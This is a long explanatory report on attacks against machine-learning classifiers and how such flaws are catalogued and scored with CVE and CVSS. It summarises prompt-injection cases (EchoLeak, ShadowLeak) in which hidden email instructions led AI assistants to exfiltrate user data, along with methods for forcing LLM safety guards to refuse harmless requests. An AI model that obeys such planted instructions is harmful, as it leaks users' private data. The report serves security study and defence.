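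Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak established prompt injection as a practical danger. It showed that the whole chain worked on a commercial product, but not that criminals had used a similar chain.

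The 2026 analysis also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email contained hidden instructions for the tool to find sensitive messages in the user's Gmail account and send their contents to an outside address. The request left from the service's own computers, so it might never have passed through monitoring software on the user's computer or company network, or through a data-loss filter that could have labeled it.

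### Measuring the distance to a wrong label

An attacker can also learn something from a misclassification even if no system acts on it. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on cancer patients' records to predict who will respond to a drug. Anyone who discovers that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has had cancer. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in the training data.

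Most of them use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on records from its training data. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that labels are enough. The attacker already has the person's record and its correct label, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The attacker

1. submits the record, and guesses that it was not in the training data if the model labels it wrongly;
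2. otherwise finds an altered record that gets a different label, and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original, as in the attack that turned a cat into a dog;
3. measures the distance between the original and the closest altered record found;
4. guesses that the original was in the training data if this distance exceeds a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a similar model on their own data and picks the distance that best separates that model's training records from other records.

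A message's distance from the decision boundary can substitute for the model's confidence. In the small mail filter, whose weights form a vector of length 1.8, a message that scores 2.5 is 2.5 / 1.8 = 1.39 from the boundary and has a spam probability of 0.92. A message that scores 0.5 is 0.28 away and has a probability of 0.62. The relationship is only approximate in a neural network, but *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that training records typically need a larger change than other records before their label flips.

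Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the attack on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time. They compared it with an attack that uses confidence scores and with a baseline that only checks whether the model's label is correct. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Data | Correct label only | Confidence scores | Distance to the boundary |
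|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |

The high baseline for CIFAR-100 reveals a lot about the network. The baseline's accuracy is

½ + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

so 83.5% means that the network was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. It had largely memorised them, a problem called overfitting, and measuring the distance added only 4.5 points. The researchers deliberately used small training sets like those in earlier work, and all their attacks weakened as the training set grew.

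Matching the confidence attack took about 2,500 queries per record, or roughly $0.25, in a test on CIFAR-10. Hiding or blurring the confidence scores doesn't stop the distance attack. A defence called MemGuard, which changes the scores but keeps the label, reduced the confidence attack on the digits to 50%, while the distance attack stayed at 57.8%. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record during training, and a strong penalty on large weights both reduced the leak. Both also made the classifier noticeably less accurate, although starting from a model already trained on other data recovered much of the loss.

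An attack with 88% accuracy would usually be less threatening than it sounds. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all the training records, so almost all the errors must be false alarms, which affect about 24% of the other records. If only one candidate in 100 were in the training data, the attack would flag about 25 people, and 24 of them would have no records in the hospital's training data.

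*OSLO* (2024) also notes that label-only attacks struggle to identify many training records while keeping false alarms rare. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) finds that few attacks of any kind combine high precision with almost no false alarms, and that a leading one needs 32 to 256 extra models. But attacks may still improve. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual search missed the nearest boundary for more than half of the records, and that searching towards every possible label worked better.

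### Adversarial training can increase the leak

The adversarial training that CERT/CC recommends can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). On CIFAR-10, the best attack correctly identified whether an image was in the training data 57.43% of the time for the ordinary network and 75.67% for one trained with projected gradient descent. On a set of face photographs, accuracy rose from 55.85% to 68.83%. All six defences they tested increased the risk.

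*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to its training inputs, but this resistance only partly carries over to new inputs. The paper's CIFAR-10 network labelled 96.08% of altered training images correctly, but only 46.61% of altered new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the network still labels it correctly, which helps infer whether the image was in the training set.

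Song and colleagues used confidence scores and chose the threshold that worked best on the records they were testing, so a real attacker might do slightly worse. But their figures imply that labels alone would reveal almost as much. By the baseline formula above, applied to altered images instead of ordinary ones, guessing "training data" whenever an altered image still gets the correct label would be right 74.7% of the time. The ordinary network mislabelled every altered image, whether or not the original was in its training data, so the same test would reveal nothing about which images it was trained on.

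So a hospital may have to choose between a classifier that outsiders can easily fool and one that reveals more about patients. The choice is easier if outsiders can't submit queries, or if the training data isn't sensitive.

### Attacks that need no wrong label

Two other attacks expose confidential information through a model's outputs, even when those outputs are correct. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs something about the training data, such as the face of a person whom a network has learned to recognise. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model, as the researchers did with Proofpoint's mail filter. For example, the three queries that revealed the small mail filter's weights would have worked even if it had labelled every message correctly.

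These attacks can still help an attacker carry out a misclassification attack. The attacker can use a stolen copy of the model as a substitute. A reconstructed picture of a face could help someone impersonate the person shown, although Sharif and colleagues expect liveness checks to detect an attacker who simply holds up the picture.

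## How can wrong labels make a service unavailable?

An attacker can also make a classifier reject inputs that it should accept, like Ben's lost email. The model keeps running, but the system becomes effectively unusable if it rejects enough messages, requests or actions. Barreno and colleagues first defined an attack on availability in this way.

### When false alarms outnumber the reviewers

Suppose a company receives 100,000 genuine messages a day and its mail filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff can review 500 flagged messages a day, so they release all 100. An attacker then raises the false alarm rate to 5%, perhaps by getting a phrase typical of spam into a signature that many senders use. The filter now flags 5,000 genuine messages a day, and the backlog grows by 4,500 a day.

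After a week, 31,500 messages are waiting. If staff review them in order of arrival, they will reach a newly flagged message about 63 days later. Once the attack stops, the filter flags 100 messages a day again. Staff can then review 400 old ones a day, so clearing the backlog takes 79 days.

The daily growth of the backlog is

100,000 × false alarm rate − 500

as long as this is above zero. An attack that raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% costs the staff time but delays almost nothing. Above 0.5%, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

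These figures exclude the hostile messages that the filter correctly flags. If there are 50 a day, they make up a third of the flagged mail before the attack and 1% during it. Tired reviewers may start releasing messages without reading them, which would let the hostile ones through too.

### Braking for a picture of a pedestrian

The projected images that CERT/CC mentions alongside the sticker attacks on cars cause more dangerous false alarms. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed pictures of people and road signs to two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X (with two generations of hardware) and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver. The attack needs a projector or a digital billboard, and the researchers put the cost of equipment at a few hundred dollars. The attacker doesn't have to know anything about the model or compute a perturbation.

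In one test, the Tesla drove at 18 mph towards a pedestrian projected onto a closed road, then automatically braked to 14 mph. In another, a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a television that stood in for a billboard, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The researchers say that 125 milliseconds was long enough to trigger a stop. In their measurements, the Tesla detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds, so an attacker who wanted reliable results might need the longer time. The Mobileye only issued false notifications, which a driver can ignore.

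Needless braking is a loss of availability because the car stops doing its job, and drivers who often experience it may switch the feature off. It also endangers anyone behind. If two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the first brakes to a halt because of a picture, and the second brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, they collide unless they were at least 42 metres apart. Unlike a mail filter, which can hold a doubtful message at little risk, a car on a motorway has no equally safe way to stop.

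Nassi and his co-authors believe Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry", so the car reacted to an object in the camera image even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. They proposed checking objects with four small neural networks, which assess light, context, surface and depth, and reported a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. The tests are good evidence that these systems reacted to pictures, but they took place on closed roads with hardware that is now several years old.

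### Making a safety filter refuse ordinary requests

Many language model services use a second model, often called a guard, to label each request as safe or unsafe. Most research on attacking guards is about getting harmful requests past them. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead made guards block harmless requests.

Their attacker has to add a short piece of text to somebody else's requests. Many programs wrap whatever the user types in a template, stored in a configuration file, before sending it to the service. The attacker might edit this file through a software flaw, or trick the user into installing a bad template. To find text that works, the attacker

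1. starts with an openly harmful request that the guard blocks;
2. uses the guard's gradients to find words that could replace those in the text, and deletes words that contribute little;
3. keeps the version with the lowest loss among those that still block enough sample requests;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3.

The loss balances effectiveness against the risk that somebody notices the text:

average loss for the answer "unsafe" + w₁ × length² + w₂ × similarity to the original harmful request

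One result was "buffs bombkup deton it", which looks more like a typing error than a request for a bomb. The table shows how often the added text caused a refusal, by its position in the request.

| Model | Access | At the end | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Query | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Query | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
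| GPT-4o | Query | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Text made to attack Llama Guard 3, using full access to that model, caused GPT-4o to refuse in only 0.7% of cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it is a reasoning model, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4o isn't usually counted as one. The GPT and Llama Guard results also aren't directly comparable, because the GPT results measure whether the model itself declines to answer, whereas Llama Guard is a separate classifier.

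The attacker must be able to edit files on the victim's computer, and somebody with that access could usually do worse than cause refusals, although refusals are harder to trace than a program that stops working. Deleting the added text ends the attack. The researchers tried two automatic fixes, which made the attack less successful, but the guards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack.

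An attacker can also get the victim to supply the input. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered everyday pictures so that guards would reject any request containing them. The attacker posts the pictures online and waits for people to use them, for example by uploading one to an image editing service. Since the attacker can't know what those people will ask, the method makes the picture itself resemble unsafe pictures. It lowers

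−log( average over j of exp( cos(f(x′), zⱼ) / τ ) )

where f(x′) is the guard's embedding of the altered picture, the zⱼ are its embeddings of a varied set of unsafe pictures, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The constant τ sets how far the most similar unsafe pictures dominate. With τ = 0.1, for example, one with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.5. A second term raises the probability of the answer "unsafe" for a few sample requests. Using many unsafe pictures matters, because the success rate was 38% with one and 85% with 100.

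When the pictures were altered by up to 16 levels, four open guards rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of realistic requests that included them. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reported, and made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time. With changes of up to 8 levels, blurring or compressing the pictures before the guard checked them lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

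The attack needs full access to the guard, and pictures made for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues regard this as useful to a rival company, whose own guard would be unaffected. But it also seriously limits the attack, because the attacker has to know which guard the service uses. Even then, the attack would hardly affect a service that handles millions of pictures unless the altered ones became popular.

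Some assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and an attacker can disrupt them by planting a document in that collection. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) reports that a single planted document could make an assistant refuse to answer a particular question. The attack needed only query access, but the documents produced by its optimisation method were easy to detect.

### Detectors flooded with false objects

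False labels can also slow a system down. An object detector, such as the one a car uses to find pedestrians, marks each object in a picture with a box and a label. Many detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence.
2. Keep the most confident box and delete any that overlap it heavily.
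3. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

If none of n boxes overlap, this procedure deletes nothing and compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) exploited this with a single perturbation that works on many images. The perturbation adds false objects while the model still detects the real ones, so the attack can go unnoticed for longer. *Overload* (2023) applied the idea to small devices like those in vehicles.

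Processing time usually rises much less than the number of comparisons does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an attack that raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The comparisons could rise about 36,000-fold, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had originally detected. The survey also covers an independent test of four published attacks on 15 versions of one family of detectors. The attacks didn't transfer between versions, and the testers calculated that they couldn't cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds when a graphics processor removed the duplicate boxes.

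Newer detectors avoid the duplicate-removal step, but a car also needs a program called a tracker to follow objects from one frame to the next. The tracker compares every new detection with every object it has on record, so 10 detections and 20 recorded objects require 200 comparisons. False objects increase the number of detections, and they also lengthen the record because the tracker keeps each object for a while after it disappears. With at most 300 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the record could grow to 9,000 objects.

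Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested this on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots. They had full access to the detectors and added a fixed pattern to every frame. With a budget of 8 levels, the detector ran as fast as before, but detection and tracking together took up to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker. No frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With a budget of 32 levels, the same combination took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines, and another tracker missed all of them. Limiting the number of objects passed to the tracker largely restored the speed but also discarded some real objects.

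*Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which proposes a defence for detectors, cites an earlier attack, SlowTrack, that raised a vehicle's crash rate to 95% in a simulator. In a later measurement, SlowTrack also reduced a standard tracking score from 57 to 1, so the car would have lost track of nearly everything as well as reacting late.

### Slowing a model without a wrong label

An energy-latency attack uses up computing time or electricity, and the model's answer can remain correct. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with inputs they called sponge examples. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, these often raised the energy use and response time of language models about 30-fold, and one increased a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes sponge examples as inputs designed to leave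 the predicted label unchanged.

Most of the effect on language models comes from making them process or produce more tokens. An input can also make more of a network's internal values nonzero, which adds work on hardware that skips zeros. An ordinary image classifier performs the same operations on every picture, so an attacker has much less to exploit. One later study found an energy increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

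Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer are more exposed to attacks on availability. In the OverThink attack, an attacker hides irrelevant puzzles in a public web page. A model that reads the page may generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still answer the user's question correctly.

Monitoring that checks a sample of labels against the right answers can reveal forced refusals, but it may miss a sponge example, because only the time, energy use or bill has changed.

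### Stricter filters are easier to jam

A stricter filter needs less evidence to block an input, so an attacker has more trouble getting hostile inputs through but can more easily make the filter refuse legitimate ones. In the small mail filter, the advertisement for a prize scores 2.5 and Ben's original message scores −2.5. Each added "meeting" lowers a score by 1, and each added "prize" raises it by 1.5. The table shows how many words an attacker has to add if the filter blocks every message that scores above a threshold T.

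| Threshold T | "meeting" added to get the advertisement delivered | "prize" added to get Ben's message blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (lenient) | 1 | 4 |
| 0 (original) | 3 | 2 |
| −2 (strict) | 5 | 1 |

For a linear filter with weights w, a hostile message with score s_h is (s_h − T)/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, and a genuine one with score s_g is (T − s_g)/‖w‖ from it. The two distances add up to

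(s_h − s_g) / ‖w‖

which doesn't depend on T. For these two messages the total is 5/1.8, or about 2.8, and moving the threshold only divides it differently. Making both attacks harder requires a model that separates the two kinds of message better.

A neural network has no such fixed total, but the trade-off still holds. Lowering the threshold only adds to the inputs that the filter blocks, so every altered input that forced a refusal before will still do so, and some new ones will too.

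Extending a filter to new kinds of input has a similar drawback. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends guards that check pictures as well as text, because attackers can otherwise hide harmful requests in the pictures. It acknowledges that such guards refuse more harmless requests, and that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer might still be able to force refusals.

The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Missing a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a projected image of one, so a carmaker may reasonably accept some false alarms. A company whose staff can review only 500 messages a day can handle far fewer.

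## How should the flaw be recorded and scored?

Security teams usually track a flaw with an identifier, a type and a severity score. The identifier is a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which refers to one flaw in a product. CVE-2018-10055, for example, is a buffer overflow in the TensorFlow library. The type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of mistakes that recur across many products, such as buffer overflows. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

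The flaw has a CERT/CC identifier, VU#425163, but no CVE number. Its CVSS table gives a base score of 0, but every rating that should be used to calculate it is blank. A score of 0 normally means that an attack does no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here it only means that nobody entered the ratings, but a program that imported the score alone would rank the flaw as harmless.

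### Does gradient descent qualify for a CVE number?

Organizations use CVE numbers to decide what to patch. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a company's network can look up that version, report CVE-2017-9788 and recommend a newer one. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, agencies usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry must have a CVE number. Assigning a number to gradient descent could therefore require agencies to fix a flaw for which no patch exists.

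Spring and colleagues checked VU#425163 against the 2020 CVE rules. About 120 organisations could assign CVE numbers at the time, including CERT/CC, so it could have assigned one to its own note.

The closest precedent is CVE-2004-2761, which covers MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Researchers can make two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, so a criminal could get a harmless file approved and then swap in a malicious one.

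But MD5 has something like an owner, because the Internet Engineering Task Force published its specification, while nobody owns gradient descent. The closest thing to a vendor would be the researchers who described the basic stochastic method for training neural networks in the late 1980s, and they have no duty to maintain it. Spring and colleagues don't think this rules out a CVE number, since people can also find vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

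Another criterion in the 2020 rules was whether the flaw violates a product's security policy. For a classifier, the policy might be an acceptable error rate. If a company accepts a mail filter that misses 1% of spam, a spammer who can get every message through has violated that policy.

How many CVE numbers a flaw gets depends on whether the algorithm can be used securely. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2006-6499. Programmers know how to avoid these problems, so each program that doesn't avoid them gets its own number. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rules called for a single number covering every product that uses it.

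This is the weakest step in their argument. An attacker has nothing to alter if a model never receives input from strangers, so isolating the model may count as a secure way to use it. The rules would then require a separate number for each exposed product.

Several of the paper's authors and other CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness. They were troubled that the flaw had no owner and that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others. Many organisations also have to fix flaws with CVE numbers promptly, and the only known remedy for this one was layered defences. The paper makes no final recommendation.

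An identifier could still be useful without a fix. Spring and colleagues hope it would get machine learning researchers and security teams talking to each other. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, argues that the lack of such identifiers for AI problems delays fixes after flaws are discovered. That is plausible for a flaw in one product, but the flaw in gradient descent remains because nobody knows how to fix it.

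### The weakness entry that already exists

*CWE-1039* is a suitable weakness entry for this flaw. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CWE list, added it in March 2018, two years before CERT/CC published its note. The entry describes products that use a mechanism such as machine learning to recognise complex inputs but don't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong result. Unlike CERT/CC's note, it isn't limited to models trained by gradient descent.

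CWE-1039 lists possible harm to integrity, availability and confidentiality, and says that the consequences depend on how an application uses the algorithm. This is appropriate because the flaw can cause anything from a misfiled photograph to a car crash.

The entry is very broad, however, covering both altered road signs and prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. MITRE asks analysts to review each case carefully before using the entry, because the list has no narrower ones beneath it. Spring and colleagues suggest that each of the 11 kinds of attack in Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue could become a weakness entry, which would leave ten to write.

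MITRE's advice on defences also conflicts with CERT/CC's. MITRE recommends transforming inputs before they reach the model, among other measures, but CERT/CC warns that such preprocessing fails as a defence when the attacker knows about it.

Few CVE records cite CWE-1039. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a European vulnerability database, gives a total of six, while CVELogic's *CWE-1039* counts three. They include

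- CVE-2025-26644, which let an attacker with local access impersonate a user of Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in;
- CVE-2025-3578, which let an attacker use the chatbot in a product called AiDex to list other users' credentials;
- CVE-2023-20071, a flaw in how the intrusion detector Snort inspects file transfers.

Only the Windows Hello record clearly describes a misclassification attack. The Snort record doesn't mention machine learning. These low totals are poor evidence that such flaws are rare, since many may never get a CVE number, and analysts may file others under a different weakness.

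### Numbering trained models instead

Another option is to number each trained model. A model file has a version and may stay in use for years, so it resembles a product more than an algorithm does. Spring and colleagues explored this idea with an imaginary entry, "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues. The shirt's printed pattern stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it.

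CVE-tee would allow much more specific advice than an entry for gradient descent. A company that uses one of these detectors to spot people could require everyone on site to wear a uniform. It could also switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

It is harder to decide which models the number covers. Xu and colleagues did not specify which model files they attacked. Faster R-CNN first appeared in one programming language, its developers later released it in another, and other people then rebuilt it in several machine learning frameworks. These versions may all fail against the same shirt, but their parameters differ, and nobody has a full list of the products that contain them.

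Almost every published model would also need an entry, because when Spring and colleagues wrote, any model could be fooled by an attacker who knew its defenses. They expected at most several hundred new entries a year, which would be manageable given that about 20,000 CVE numbers were assigned in 2019. But the entries would stay open indefinitely, and researchers might stop sharing their models if each one came with a public record of its flaws.

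NVIDIA opposes assigning CVE numbers to models, with a possible exception for deliberately backdoored ones. It argues that CVE numbers exist to help security teams find and fix flaws in software, while most attacks on models exploit the way models are expected to behave. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, since it makes AI chips and publishes models, but the exception is sensible. A company can replace a backdoored model with a clean copy, whereas no copy of YOLOv2 is known to detect people in every T-shirt printed with a pattern meant to hide them.

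Spring and colleagues mention Apple's Face ID entry, CVE-2019-8760, as a possible example of a CVE number given to a model, though it seems closer to an ordinary product entry. A 3D replica of the owner's face could unlock the phone, and Apple fixed this by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple controlled both the model and the phone's software, so it could send a new model to its customers. The Windows Hello record is similar, since it lists the affected versions of Windows and the build that fixed each one. Users only need to install the update and don't have to know how the model works.

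Apple released no details of its fix, so outsiders can't tell whether the new model resists replicas in general or only ones like those in the original report.

### What the rules say in 2026

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bar the organisations that assign CVE numbers from basing a decision solely on the type of technology. The rules name artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. An organisation therefore can't reject a flaw just because it is in a model, but other rules matter more for misclassification attacks.

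| Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Getting past an inherently imperfect detector is normally not a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | A spam message that slips past a filter gets no number |
| A physical attack is normally not a vulnerability, unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy against it | A face lock that accepts a mask is a stronger case than a car misled by stickers |
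| A specification that nobody can use securely gets a single number | Gradient descent might get one number for all products |
| Every record must name at least one product that is, or may be, affected | An entry for gradient descent alone is hard to write |
| An organisation that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number | Borderline flaws get one |

The rule on detectors helps explain why evading a mail filter usually gets no CVE number. Proofpoint's filter does have one, but for exposing its scores, a specific flaw that the company could fix. The Cylance antivirus program is a borderline case, because the same text disguised so many malicious files that, at least until the update, an analyst could call the program's technique fundamentally ineffective.

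The rules don't specify whether gradient descent should have a number. They clearly allow entries for algorithms, since they cite the MD5 entry as an example of an algorithm that became insecure as computers got faster, but it is unclear whether a training method counts as a product.

People within the CVE Program have disagreed about such cases. In December 2024, the CVE Program (2024) recorded a Board member's warning that outside organisations might shape the Program's scope in AI if it didn't set clear guidelines. The following month, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from its AI Working Group's survey on which cases should get a number. By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather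 than in the models themselves. If that view prevails, a misclassification flaw will probably get a number only when it affects a particular product.

### One flaw, three scores

CVSS version 3.1 asks eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how easy the attack is, three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one asks whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Analysts are supposed to assume the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues answered the questions for VU#425163 as follows:

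- An attacker can force the error over a network.
- The attack has low complexity, because a program can carry it out.
- The attacker needs no privileges, and no user has to do anything.
- Scope changes, because the wrong label can alter the behaviour of the car or robot that contains the model.
- Confidentiality loss is none, which they assumed for the sake of argument.
- Integrity loss is high, because the attacker controls the label.
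- Availability loss is high, because a car that changes lanes could crash.

CVSS turns each answer into a number. The four answers about ease of attack give

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

which is the highest possible value. The three losses combine into

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

where C, I and A are each 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. If the scope is unchanged, the score is

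6.42 × loss + exploitability

and if the scope changes, it is

1.08 × ( 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵ + exploitability )

CVSS caps both at 10 and rounds them up to one decimal place. If there is no impact at all, the score is 0.

The table compares Spring and colleagues' answers with those for two milder cases. The answers about ease of attack are the same in every row, and confidentiality loss is always none.

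| Scope | Integrity loss | Availability loss | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | High | High | 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.42 | 10.0 |
| Unchanged | High | None | 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482 | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | None | 1.412 + 3.887 = 5.299 | 5.3 |

The training algorithm could be the same in all three rows, even though the 10.0 could be for a model used in a car and the 5.3 for one used in a photo album. An analyst who knows only that a model was trained by gradient descent therefore can't tell which score applies.

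The top score of 10.0 combines the easy access of an online service with the consequences of a car crash, so it doesn't describe one realistic attack. The attack on the Tesla used stickers on a road. If an analyst counted that as a physical attack and kept the other answers, exploitability would fall to 0.915 and the score to 7.3. Spring and colleagues also doubted that 10.0 was reasonable. They suspected that CVSS was at fault, since people already complain that it works badly for medical devices, robots and industrial equipment.

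CVSS scores also aren't proportional to harm. In the earlier illustration, an attack on a car had about 1,100 times the expected harm of an attack on a photo album, yet scores of 7.3 and 5.3 look fairly close. The base score measures technical severity, and its designers say it shouldn't decide priorities on its own.

Scoring a particular product is easier but still leaves room for judgement. Microsoft gave the Windows Hello flaw 5.1, rating it as a local attack of high complexity with a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality or availability. With those ratings, the formula gives 1.437 + 3.595 = 5.03, which rounds up to 5.1. But someone who signs in as another user can presumably read that user's files. If Microsoft had also rated the loss of confidentiality as high, the score would have been 6.7.

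### Does CVSS 4.0 help?

CVSS version 4.0 replaces the question about scope with two sets of losses, one for the vulnerable system and one for any subsequent system that the attack also harms. For a classifier, the two systems can be the classifier component and the rest of the system around it. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Deployment | Vulnerable system (the classifier) | Subsequent system (what acts on the label) |
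|---|---|---|
| Photo album | Low integrity loss | No loss |
| Face lock on confidential files | High integrity loss | High confidentiality loss |
| Car that leaves its lane | High integrity loss | High integrity and availability loss |

In CVSS 3.1, the high availability loss for VU#425163 comes from a car crash, but the finished score doesn't show whether the car or the classifier stopped working. Version 4.0 improves on this by scoring the two separately. It also has an optional field for safety, which the triad doesn't cover, but filling it in doesn't change the base score.

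CVSS version 4.0 can't supply missing facts about a deployment. An analyst who scores gradient descent could reasonably rate the integrity loss in the classifier as high, but would have to guess the losses to other systems or leave them blank. The analyst also has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If it is the whole car, the lane change counts as a loss to the vulnerable system.

Analysts can still make mistakes. The AiDex flaw's version 4.0 score of 9.3 is based partly on the attacker needing no privileges, but the same record describes the attacker as an authenticated user, who would normally need at least an account.

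### Deciding what to fix first

Spring and colleagues instead recommend Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads to a decision about what to do rather than a number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now adds some SSVC answers to CVE records. It recorded no known exploitation for either Windows Hello or AiDex. It listed the Windows Hello attack as impossible to automate, with a partial technical impact, and the AiDex attack as possible to automate, with a total technical impact. These answers give a security team more information than a single score, but they too describe particular products and would be hard to give for an algorithm.

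Neither CVSS nor SSVC was designed specifically for AI, but Microsoft's rating guide does cover machine learning flaws. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes that the field adopt dynamic scores and AI-specific measures of impact. A dynamic score makes sense for a classifier, because its owner may retrain it or connect it to something more dangerous. But dynamic scoring is only a proposal, and the Windows Hello and AiDex records both use ordinary CVSS.

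Better scores would not be enough for an organisation to decide which flaws to fix first. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organisation can't tell from it whether to fix that vulnerability first. That depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the organisation's systems.

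A company can't answer those questions until it knows which of its products contain the affected model. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components, its dependencies and the limits on how it should be used. With this list, a company could search for YOLOv2 much as it now searches for an old version of Apache. Vendors would have to supply most of the list, but according to CERT/CC, they tend not to disclose even which algorithms they use.

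## Can training produce a model that cannot be fooled?

No known training method produces a model that cannot be fooled, even for small images and small changes to them. Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. But the best such model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still gets about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack. Other methods can prove that the model's label for an image won't change if the change to the image is within a certain size, called the certified radius, but this radius is usually small.

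### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as a minimum over the parameters of a maximum over the changes that the budget allows. A program usually can't find the exact maximum for a neural network. It runs an attack to approximate it, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered input with the correct label:

δ⋆ ≈ arg max over δ in S of L( f(θ, x + δ), y )

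θ ← θ − η ∇θ L( f(θ, x + δ⋆), y )

The small mail filter has weights of 1.5 for "prize" and −1 for "meeting" and a constant of −0.5. In this example, the spammer may add "meeting" up to three times. The worst allowed change to the advertisement is to add all three, which lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.97. The filter then trains on this altered message, labelled as spam. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.62 and −0.81 and the constant becomes −0.44. The altered advertisement now scores 0.37, so the filter catches it.

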